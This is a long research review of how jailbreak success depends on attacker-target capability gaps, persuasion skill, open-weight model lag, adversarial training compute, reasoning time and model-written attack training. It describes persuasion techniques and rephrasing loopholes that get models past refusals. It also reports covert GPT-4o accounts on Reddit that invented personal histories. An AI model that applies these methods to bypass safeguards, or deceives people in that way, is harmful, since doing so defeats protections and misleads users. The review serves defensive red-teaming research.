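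Information about the person made surprisingly little difference, though that is what "fit to the reader" would ordinarily mean. The number of checkable claims a model made did matter. A plain instruction to supply facts worked better than storytelling, one of the eight strategies in the experiment. The facts were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o received that instruction, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.

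A 2026 successor, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), compared models with expert persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters still lost after practicing against the AI and studying how it would have replied in their old conversations. They matched the model only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending each one. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

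Telling a model to argue with facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. Instructing the models to argue with information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

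The effects are probably smaller outside the laboratory. Participants in these studies were paid, and a typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a median person and that of a median professional, because its visible influence on the world has been modest.

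Linch also describes a laboratory test that seems to have underestimated a model. OpenAI's raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum that the test imitated, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds, partly by inventing personal histories. Because two tests of the same model can differ this much, there is good reason not to infer a trend from scores on different tests.

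### Persuading people and persuading models

A persuasive text that works on people may not work on a target model. The experiments with people measure a change of opinion, while a jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a forbidden answer, even if the effect wears off within the hour. A person may also remember a failed attempt and become suspicious, but an attacker can repeat the same argument many times to a model that keeps no memory between conversations.

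Some of what makes AI persuasive depends on human limits. A debater needs over a minute to write 50 words, and a listener can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, but a target model can read and write as fast as the attacker's model. People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. That explanation doesn't apply to a model reading a jailbreak.

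*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models as judges of legal arguments, notes that larger models have generally been better at persuading people, perhaps up to a ceiling. This doesn't establish whether larger models are harder or easier to persuade.

Models give way to argument. University of Arizona News (2026) reports that seven models yielded to misinformed pressure over the course of a conversation, a weakness that single-question tests could miss. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that classic persuasion techniques raised a model's compliance with forbidden requests from 33 to 72 percent across 28,000 conversations.

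The same group's 2026 retest covered 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the techniques raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. The two studies started from nearly the same rate, but the techniques multiplied the odds of compliance by about five in 2025 and by about two in 2026.

This is only rough evidence of a trend, because the studies used different models and all three in the retest were their companies' smaller ones. It is also evidence about the defense, since the techniques were already well known from research on people and the change was in how strongly the targets reacted to them. Testing whether more persuasive models make better attackers would require varying the model that writes the attacks while keeping the target the same. Attackers with higher scores in the social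 sciences tend to succeed more often, which hints that more persuasive models do make better attackers.

Skill at persuading people could still help an attacker directly when a person decides who gets access to a less restricted model. With a more convincing cover story, the attacker might not need a jailbreak.

### Measured and assumed growth

Researchers have measured improvement in only one of the three components, fit to the reader, and only for human readers. The evidence includes gains from scale and post-training, as well as a comparison across model generations. An earlier study found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human campaign advertising, but Chen and colleagues found that newer models clearly beat such advertising in a similar setting. On immigration, a conversation with one of four models raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5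 for a campaign video.

Quality has probably improved as well, but the tests of verse and fiction were each run at a single point in time. The large gain in fiction came from fine-tuning, at a median cost of \$81 per author, rather than from a newer model. The models in that study date from 2024, and today's may well write better without fine-tuning. Showing this would require giving successive generations of models the same task and having the same kinds of readers judge the results.

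It is only an assumption that models' answers are becoming more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined answers from 43 of the older models that Jiang's team had tested, and 90.2 percent of those answers compared time to a river, versus 80.5 percent for the newer models. The difference may not reflect progress, because the two groups received slightly different prompts and came from different companies. Some of the newer models also gave several metaphors in one answer. Among the new answers that gave only one, 85.1 percent used the river.

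## How success depends on the gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested whether better models make better attackers by having many models attack the same targets. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) The first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and the revision covers more than 600. The revision also changed "laws" in the title to "trends", which is probably the better word.

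Language models wrote all the attacks, imitating human red-teamers. There were 29 targets, and each faced about 20 attackers on average. Every attacker tried to get help with the same 50 harmful behaviors. It had up to 25 attempts at each, and only the best attempt counted, so the attack success rates are much higher than they would be for a single attempt.

Panfilov and colleagues measured models' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from physics to law. They found that models with higher scores were better attackers, and that success fell sharply once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's. They also found that an attacker's social science scores predicted its success better than its STEM scores did.

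Fifty behaviors is a small sample for any one pair. If an attacker's true success rate is 31 percent, its measured rate could easily be anywhere from 18 to 44 percent. The trends are more reliable because they draw on hundreds of pairs, but all the pairs share the same 50 behaviors, so adding more pairs can't correct for anything unusual about those behaviors.

### The formula

A difference in exam scores is an awkward measure of a difference in ability. Going from 50 to 51 percent is a trivial improvement, while going from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of mistakes. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score $p$ to its logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

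$$\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50 percent has a logit of 0, and the logit grows without limit as the score approaches 100 percent. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the capability gap is

$$G=\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t)$$

and the attack success rate $S$ follows

$$\text{logit}(S)=kG+b$$

Here $k$ measures how strongly success depends on the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally able. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the formula to each target separately. The median values were $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$.

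A gap of 1 means the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly are about 2.7 times the target's. Against a target that scores 50 percent, an attacker that scores 73 percent has a gap of +1, and one that scores 27 percent has a gap of −1. With a gap of +1, the formula gives $1.73-0.79=0.94$, which is the logit of a 72 percent success rate.

| Capability gap | $kG+b$ | Success within 25 attempts | Implied success per attempt |
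|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.94 | 72% | 5% |
| 0 | −0.79 | 31% | 1.5% |
| −1 | −2.52 | 7% | 0.3% |

The last column shows the average number of attempts per success, which rises from about 20 at a gap of +1 to more than 300 at a gap of −1. These averages assume that the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true of an attacker that can change its approach.

An attacker as able as its target fails on most requests, because $b$ is negative. An attacker needs a gap of about 0.46 to succeed half the time. If the target scores 50 percent on the exam, the attacker must score about 61 percent.

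### When attacker and target both improve

Suppose that attacker and target both improve, and that each one's logit rises by the same amount $c$. The gap is then

$$(\text{logit}(a)+c)-(\text{logit}(t)+c)=\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t)$$

which is what it was before, so the predicted success rate doesn't change either. For example, an attacker that scores 60 percent should succeed 65 percent of the time against a target that scores 40 percent. If both logits rise by 1, the scores become 80 and 64 percent, and the attacker should still succeed 65 percent of the time.

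Equal gains in percentage points can change predicted success. If both models gain 20 points, reaching 80 and 60 percent, predicted success rises to 71 percent. The claim that both sides improved equally is therefore ambiguous without a stated scale.

In this formula, equal growth favors neither side, whereas in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model it favored the attacker at first and the defender later. If models' writing improves along with their general ability, and both sides use models of the same generation, attacks should work about as often as they do now, according to the formula.

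There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. One comes from how the researchers fitted the formula. For a single target, $t$ never changes, so the formula can be rearranged as

$$\text{logit}(S)=k\,\text{logit}(a)+\big[b-k\,\text{logit}(t)\big]$$

where everything in the brackets is one fixed number. The results for that target can show how success depends on the attacker's ability, but not how it depends on the target's. The evidence on targets comes from comparing different ones, and they differ in more than ability. Newer models tend to be more capable, but their developers have also had longer to learn how to train refusals. Some of the apparent protection from being capable may really come from that training. The effect of the attacker's ability is therefore better established than the effect of the target's.

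The second reason is that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure creative ability. None of its questions require a model to write a poem or win an argument. A model could become a much better writer without its score changing, and the formula would then predict no change in its success as an attacker.

### Social science scores and persuasion

The result on social science scores looks like evidence that creative ability matters, because persuading someone takes some understanding of how people think, which the social sciences study. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities to limit how effective the models are as attackers.

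The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because multiple-choice questions about psychology or economics test knowledge. A model can know what psychologists have found about persuasion and still write unconvincing arguments. Post-training changed how persuasive models were in the political experiments, and a social science exam might not detect that change.

Social science scores may be the better predictor only because training on mathematics and code distorts them less than STEM scores, not because they reflect persuasive skill. Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, since all the scores depend partly on general ability with language. But developers train some models intensively on mathematics and code, which can raise STEM scores without making a model better at conversation.

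An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Let an attacker's success depend entirely on its general language ability, which varies across models with a standard deviation of 1. Let the social science score equal that ability plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.3, and let the STEM score equal the same ability plus unrelated variation of 0.8. The correlation between success and a score with unrelated variation $\sigma$ is

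$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

This gives 0.96 for social science and 0.78 for STEM, although persuasion plays no part.

An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train a copy of a model to be more persuasive, check that its exam scores hadn't changed, and set both versions on the same targets. If the persuasive version succeeded more often, the difference would have to come from the training. The work on political persuasion has already produced suitable pairs of models. Until someone runs such a test, it's reasonable to suspect that persuasive skill helps attackers, since classic persuasion techniques raised models' compliance in the experiments by Meincke and colleagues. The exam scores add only a little evidence for this.

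### Will people stop being able to jailbreak models?

Because models keep improving and people mostly don't, Panfilov and colleagues infer that attackers of fixed ability, such as human red-teamers, may become ineffective against future models. To apply the formula to people, they assume that a human attacker would score 89.8 percent on the exam. With the median values of $k$ and $b$, the formula gives the following predictions.

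| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

UK AISI's jailbreak testers took much longer to break a newer model than an earlier one, which fits the direction of this forecast. But they still broke the newer one, so their results don't show that people have become ineffective.

The increase from about 10 minutes to seven hours is also too large for the capability gap to explain easily. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the odds of success, a 42-fold increase requires the gap to change by $\ln(42)/1.73$, or about 2.2. If the old target scored 80 percent on the exam, the new one would have to score 97 percent. This rough calculation suggests that most of the improvement came from better safeguards rather than a more capable target. The testers also saved time on the first attack because it was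 already public and they did not have to invent it.

The assumed score of 89.8 percent is also a problem, because hardly anyone could get it alone on an exam that covers law, physics and many other subjects. If a skilled red-teamer would actually score 50 percent, the formula predicts a success rate of 1 percent against a target that scores 90 percent, which is hard to reconcile with how often experts have succeeded. Skill at jailbreaking probably depends on something other than exam knowledge, such as experience with how models fail, which a red-teamer can keep gaining as models improve.

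Red-teamers can also have an AI write and revise their attacks. Their ability is then no longer fixed, and it isn't obvious how the formula should score the two working together. The forecast is more plausible for people who work unaided and have limited time. Results on persuasion are consistent with it in their case, since elite debaters still lost to a model after practicing against it.

### Exceptions and measurement problems

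Four early models in Meta's Llama family resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would suggest, which shows that a target can be hard to attack without being very capable. This extra resistance corresponds to a lower $b$ in the formula. Lowering $b$ by 1 would reduce an equally able attacker's success rate from 31 to 14 percent.

Other evidence shows that developers can achieve such a reduction deliberately. Chua and colleagues' training method cut the success of known attacks on two small models by a factor of more than four. According to the formula, the capability gap would have to move from 0 to −1 to reduce success that much. The comparison is loose because the attacks were different, but a change in training seems able to reduce attack success as much as a large advance in general ability.

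The early Llama models may owe some of their robustness to refusing too much, which a test of only harmful requests can't detect. Robustness under one test also doesn't guarantee robustness under another. Llama 2 7B Chat, from the same early period, eventually complied with most of the plainly worded requests that Chouldechova and colleagues kept repeating.

Verse is another exception, because smaller models often resisted harmful poems better than larger models from the same company. Those tests used the same poems and literary rewrites for every target. The capability gap may matter more when an attacker adapts to its target.

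The exam becomes a poor measure at the top of its range because most benchmarks contain some faulty questions, so even a perfect model can't reach 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, adjusts for known errors when it combines benchmarks into an overall index. The first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had an error rate of about 40 percent, so Epoch rescales its scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100 percent.

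A ceiling on scores has a large effect on logits. Suppose that nobody can score above 95 percent on an exam because the remaining questions are marked wrongly. An attacker scores 93 percent and a target 90 percent. With the raw scores, the gap in logits is 0.39 and the predicted success rate is 47 percent. If the scores are rescaled so that 95 percent becomes 100, they rise to 97.9 and 94.7 percent, the gap is 0.95, and the predicted success rate is 70 percent. These numbers are invented, and rescaling would also require fitting $k$ and $b$ again. Near the ceiling, a few wrongly marked questions can change a forecast more than a real difference between models. The predictions for human attackers in the table above have this weakness, since they depend on how far above 90 percent a target scores.

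Panfilov and colleagues used a single judge to decide which attacks had succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied eight judging methods to the same model answers. The success rates depended on the judge and on the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful. In one comparison, the choice changed which model appeared more robust. The experiment covered only two open models and two attacks, so it can't show how much a different judge would change Panfilov and colleagues' results.

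Simple judging errors would probably make the capability gap look less important than it is. If a judge misjudges 10 percent of both successes and failures, true rates of 72, 31 and 7 percent become measured rates of 68, 35 and 16 percent, and the apparent value of $k$ falls from 1.73 to about 1.2. A judge could also make the gap look more important than it is, for instance by mistaking weak targets' clumsy answers for harmful ones. The general finding that stronger attackers do better against the same target is less vulnerable to this problem, because the judge reads answers from the same model throughout.

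Measures of general ability also miss the effects of specialized training. OpenAI trained a model specifically to attack other models, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it had some success against every model it trained against. Such training could make a model a much better attacker than its exam score indicates, just as refusal training can make a model harder to attack. If both kinds of training become common, general ability will be a weaker predictor of how well models attack or defend.

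Later tests bear on the formula only indirectly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that three Claude models' resistance to 7,826 harmful requests did not follow the order of their age, though the newest model faced a different attacker. In Galisai and colleagues' test of literary rewrites, a model's developer predicted its resistance better than its capability did. Neither result contradicts the finding about attackers, because neither study compared many attackers on the same target. Both give more reason to doubt that a target's general ability is enough to protect it.

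### Who has access to the stronger model

The formula treats attacker and defender alike, but they don't have access to the same models. A developer can test its safeguards with unreleased models. Most attackers have to use either a released model that runs on its developer's computers, where safeguards may block them or monitoring may expose them, or an open-weight model, which they can run privately and train to stop refusing.

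Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. As of December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Other estimates range from four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, or 8 index points, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to May 2026. An estimate from October 2025 was around three months.

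How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability being tested and on whether the test is public. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for tasks that a model hasn't practiced. None of these estimates measures how well the models write attacks, and a specialized attacker could be further ahead or behind.

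A lag of a few months gives the newest closed models some protection, but a closed model released last year stays the same while open-weight models improve. In Epoch's index, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while GPT-5.5, released the same week, scores 158.2. These scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 may not be ahead of GPT-5. But after about eight months, attackers had free access to a model roughly as capable as GPT-5.

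The formula can show how this changes an attacker's chances. Let the best closed models improve by $g$ logits a year, let open-weight models lag by $L$ months, and let a target be $m$ months old. An attacker with the newest open-weight model then has a capability gap of

$$G=\frac{g(m-L)}{12}$$

The gap is negative while the target's age is less than the lag and positive afterward. The following rates assume a hypothetical improvement of 1 logit a year and use the median values of $k$ and $b$.

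| Age of the target | Success with a 4-month lag | Success with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| New | 20% | 14% |
| 6 months | 38% | 28% |
| 12 months | 59% | 48% |
| 18 months | 77% | 69% |

Three extra months of lag matter much less than a year of age. The calculation also assumes that the developer leaves the target unchanged and in service, but the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or withdraw it. A company that keeps old models available has to keep improving their safeguards just to prevent attack success rates from rising.

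These numbers exaggerate the danger in one respect. An attacker who has an unrestricted model as capable as the target may not need the target, because the unrestricted model can often supply whatever information the attacker wants. A jailbreak adds the most when the target is more capable than anything the attacker already has, which is also when the formula gives the lowest chance of success. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, many successful attacks on old models would rate as adding little or nothing beyond existing tools.

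The exception is a target with access that the attacker lacks. An old model that can read a company's files or send messages from the company's accounts is worth attacking even if its knowledge is limited. Businesses may also be slow to replace a model that works well in such a role, so older models could be among the targets with valuable access.

Developers have an advantage before release, when they can use their strongest models to look for weaknesses. If an internal attacker is half a logit ahead of the new model, the formula gives it a success rate of 52 percent. In the invented example, an outsider with a four-month lag would succeed 20 percent of the time. The developer should therefore discover many attacks that outsiders would struggle to find. It still has to fix the weaknesses it discovers. Even a very capable model can also miss unusual disguises if it keeps writing the same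 few kinds.

The defender's advantage may disappear in the safeguards around the model. A developer that checks every message usually wants a small, cheap classifier, which may be much less capable than the model that wrote the attack. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), every attacking model found inputs that a cheap classifier misjudged. GPT-5 did best, but the other models did not rank by size.

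Panfilov and colleagues fitted the formula to models that answer requests, so putting a classifier's exam score into it would be a mistake. A classifier only labels text, and a small model can be trained to do that well. An attacker also has to get the same input past both the classifier and the main model. Suppose an attack has a 31 percent chance of getting past the model and a 72 percent chance of getting past the classifier. If the two fail independently, the attack gets past both 22 percent of the time, so even a weak classifier stops more than a quarter of the attacks that would have worked. If the same disguises fool both, the classifier may stop none of them. A defender therefore gains more from a classifier whose mistakes differ from the main model's than from a smaller copy of that model.

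## What happens when both sides spend more compute

The capability gap is the difference in ability between two models, but either side can also spend more computing power (compute) on the models it already has. An attacker can search longer for an input that works, while a defender can train the target against more attacks or let it reason longer before answering.

### How adversarial training works

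Adversarial training, or training a model on attacks made against it, has a compact mathematical form:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in T} L\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct response, and $t$ is a change that doesn't alter the correct response, such as rewriting a request as a story. $L$ measures the error of the model $f$. The attacker looks for the change in the set $T$ that causes the largest error, and training adjusts the model to make that error as small as possible.

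No one can check every possible change, so developers alternate between attacking the model and training it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this method in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

1. Attack the current model on a random selection of training examples.
2. Add 200 attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary.
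4. Repeat with a stronger attack, because the old one now rarely works.

The ordinary examples keep the model from forgetting its original task. The pool also keeps attacks from earlier rounds, though the sampling favors recent ones and those the model gets most wrong.

The method's weakness is the set $T$. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can't know in advance every change an attacker might make. They compare the result to whack-a-mole, with developers training against known attacks while attackers find new ones.

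### What more compute buys each side

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute attackers and defenders used on two families of open models. They tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion. Six of the seven tasks required a model to choose between two labels: detecting spam, judging whether a movie review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless, checking whether two passwords matched, and identifying the longer of two words. The seventh task, used only with the Qwen models, was to refuse harmful requests.

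In classification, an attack succeeds if the model labels an example correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterward, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Adding attack compute had a much more reliable effect, raising the success rate smoothly at every model size.

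Adversarial training worked quickly. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5 percent. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2 percent of the time, given how much the defender had spent on training. They plotted the answer with both axes on logarithmic scales, where a straight line of slope $s$ means

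$$A=cD^{\,s}$$

with $A$ the attack compute, $D$ the defense compute and $c$ a constant. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to match every doubling by the defender. The slopes were below 1 for every model size, so attackers could keep their success rate at 2 percent while increasing their spending more slowly than defenders did.

An illustrative slope of 0.5 shows what this means over time.

| Defense compute | Attack compute needed for 2% success | Defense compute per unit of attack compute |
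|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

When defenders quadruple their compute, attackers need only double theirs. The last column shows Garfinkel and Dafoe's first measure of the offense-defense balance, which keeps growing. Defense still works in this example because each attack takes more compute, but the compute needed for defense rises faster.

The slope describes growth, not how much compute each side uses. In a talk on earlier results from the same project, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) said that defenders needed orders of magnitude more compute than attackers. However, the attack figure covers a single input, while the defender trains the model once and then uses it for everyone. If training takes a million times as much compute as one attack, attackers will have used more compute than the defender once they have made more than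 a million attempts. This total matters little if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

### Why larger models could favor defense

The slope below 1 applies to a model of fixed size. Howe and colleagues also found that the whole line shifted as models grew, so that with the same amount of compute used for adversarial training, a larger model took more compute to attack. If the shift continues, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending.

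How large must the shift be? Suppose a developer moves to a larger model, which multiplies the attacker's cost by $m$ at the same defense spending, and also multiplies its defense spending by $r$. The attacker's cost then rises by a factor of $m r^{s}$, and the defender gains ground if

$$m r^{s}>r,\quad\text{or}\quad m>r^{\,1-s}$$

With the illustrative slope of 0.5 and a fourfold rise in defense spending, the larger model has to make attacks more than twice as expensive for the attacker's cost to rise faster than the defender's. If it makes them three times as expensive, the attacker's cost rises sixfold while the defender's rises fourfold.

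But part of the measured shift has little to do with resistance, because every attack in the study had to run the target many times, and larger targets take more compute to run. Gleave adds that larger models are more valuable to break into, which gives attackers a reason to spend more on attacks. The talk's conclusion, that the balance heavily favored offense and changed little with size, is gloomier than the final paper's.

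A reanalysis of the spam results, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), better shows how model size affects the defender by measuring the training needed to bring attack success down to 10 percent. The number of training examples fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times larger needs about 38 percent as many. If each example takes ten times as much compute, the total for robustness training still rises almost fourfold. But the compute for training the original model rises tenfold, so robustness training takes a smaller share of the overall compute. This held only for training on a strong attack, and no model of any size reached the target when trained on a weak attack that tried random tokens.

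### Token strings and prose

All the attacks in Howe and colleagues' experiments added a short string of tokens, chosen by an automated search, to the input. Most of these strings read as gibberish, so the slopes don't directly measure how much compute it takes to resist a well-written story.

There is also reason to doubt that the resistance would carry over to stories. The models trained against strings at the end of the text. When the string appeared a little before the end, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When it appeared at the very beginning, no model size resisted reliably. That last test was expensive and ran only once, but moving a string seems a much smaller change than replacing it with a story.

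In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that use token strings with attacks written in natural language. They measured how much compute an attacker used to get harmful answers to half of 200 requests, and how many requests succeeded within ten attempts. These are their results for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Kind of attack | Rise in compute from smaller to larger model | Success on smaller model | Success on larger model |
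|---|---|---|---|
| Token strings | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| Requests reworded by an attacker model | 2.5-fold | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates, mostly in ordinary language | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

Much of the large difference in compute comes from how it is counted. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so attacking it should take 14 times as much compute even if it were no harder to fool. The totals also include running a judge of fixed size after every attempt, which hides part of the rise for attacks that use little compute. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends counting calls to the target, the attacker and the judge separately, which would avoid this problem. The success rates are easier to interpret, and they show that the larger model was somewhat better protected against attacks that use token strings but hardly any better against attacks written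 in natural language.

Training a model on adversarial requests in natural language doesn't necessarily protect it against token strings either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 4B that its developers had trained this way. The attacker model's success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent, but the token strings' success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent.

### Spending compute on reasoning

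A defender can also spend compute when a request arrives. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning doesn't require a list of known attacks. It also improves ordinary answers, so the extra compute isn't spent only on defense, but the defender has to spend it on every message.

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack. They used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no adversarial training for the tasks. In one experiment, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer.

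With misuse requests, however, an attacker model succeeded within a few attempts by rephrasing the request, no matter how long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, but an attacker can often rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly violates the rules, even though the answer is still somewhat useful for the original purpose. They compare the safety policy to the law and the model to a judge, since more time to think helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't fix a loophole in it.

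Skilled writing is well suited to finding such loopholes because a story can supply a plausible harmless purpose, and the target then has to judge whether that purpose is real.

People found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned longer. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, around 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successes, so the differences between neighboring levels may be due to chance, but the doubling from lowest to highest is substantial.

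Later work has found both larger and smaller effects. In *CAVEAT* (2026), AI agents shopped in an environment designed to steer them toward poor purchases. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 90 percent at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7 to 50 percent at medium effort and then stopped improving. By contrast, an attacker model trained against GPT-5.6-Terra in *Climbing the Hill* (2026) succeeded on 19.4 percent of single attempts at low effort and 17.6 percent at high effort. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that extra reasoning protected OpenAI's models but helped other companies' models inconsistently. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) found that extra reasoning made models more likely to refuse harmful aims they had to infer, though some unsafe answers remained.

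The content of a model's reasoning probably explains some of this variation. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of a model's reasoning that concerned safety and found it was larger in refusals than in successful jailbreaks. The share fell as attacks became more complex. A model can therefore reason at length about an elaborate request, with very little of that reasoning about whether to carry it out. *RAPO* trains models to reason more about safety when a request is complex.

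Reasoning also seems to supplement other defenses more than replace them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute helped most when a model was already robust, for example after adversarial training. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that small open models can benefit too, but found that more reasoning made models less robust when attackers could see it. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it.

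### Training on model-written attacks

Adversarial training against attacks written in prose needs many examples, and language models can write them. The defender lets one model attack another, collects the attempts that work, and trains the target to refuse them. As the target improves, the attacker has to find new approaches, which become the next round's training data.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this loop can go wrong. The attacker may find a few high-reward attacks and keep repeating them, so the defender learns to resist only those. The defender may also lose its resistance to old attacks while it trains on new ones.

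DACE's attacker first learns to rewrite requests and identify the approach it is using. There are 120 possible approaches, each combining one of 12 kinds of harm with one of 10 styles, such as slang, role play and historical settings. The attacker and defender then take turns training over ten rounds, and each stays fixed while the other trains.

To encourage variety, DACE gives the attacker a bonus based on the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of stored attacks in cell $i$:

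$$R_{\text{variety}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}}}{\text{largest possible increase in }H}\right)$$

The attacker earns the full bonus of 1 for an attack in the emptiest cell and may earn nothing for one in a crowded cell. A failed attack earns half the bonus, which gives the attacker some reason to keep exploring cells where it hasn't succeeded yet. Rewarding new wording alone would be less useful, because a model can reword the same trick endlessly.

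For the defender's tendency to forget, DACE keeps successful attacks and mixes them into later training, with 32 old attacks for every 64 new ones. It estimates how dangerous each stored attack still is as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

where $s$ counts the times the attack worked and $f$ the times it failed. Both counts shrink by 10 percent each round, so old evidence gradually loses weight. The method mostly replays attacks with high estimates but sometimes picks ones with little evidence, so one lucky refusal doesn't remove a dangerous attack from training.

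Yu and colleagues tested the system with each part removed in turn. Without the variety bonus, the attacker covered only 34.7 percent of the grid. Without the replay, coverage stayed at 99.1 percent, but early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as they did against the full system. An earlier method, MAGIC, has neither part. After 300 training steps, its attacker succeeded on an average of 14 percent of requests to four models it hadn't trained against, down from 33 percent before training. DACE's attacker reached 68 percent. Training against an attacker too specialized to threaten other models is unlikely to improve a defender much.

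Near the end of training, DACE's attacker used 88 percent of the cells and MAGIC's used 46 percent, but the effective number of approaches, $\exp(H)$, was only 32 for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. These two numbers are close because DACE's attacker still concentrated its attacks in relatively few of the cells it used. DACE's stored attacks were more varied, with an effective number of 74. Because models repeat themselves so much by default, a defender probably benefits from saving rare attacks as well as asking for new ones.

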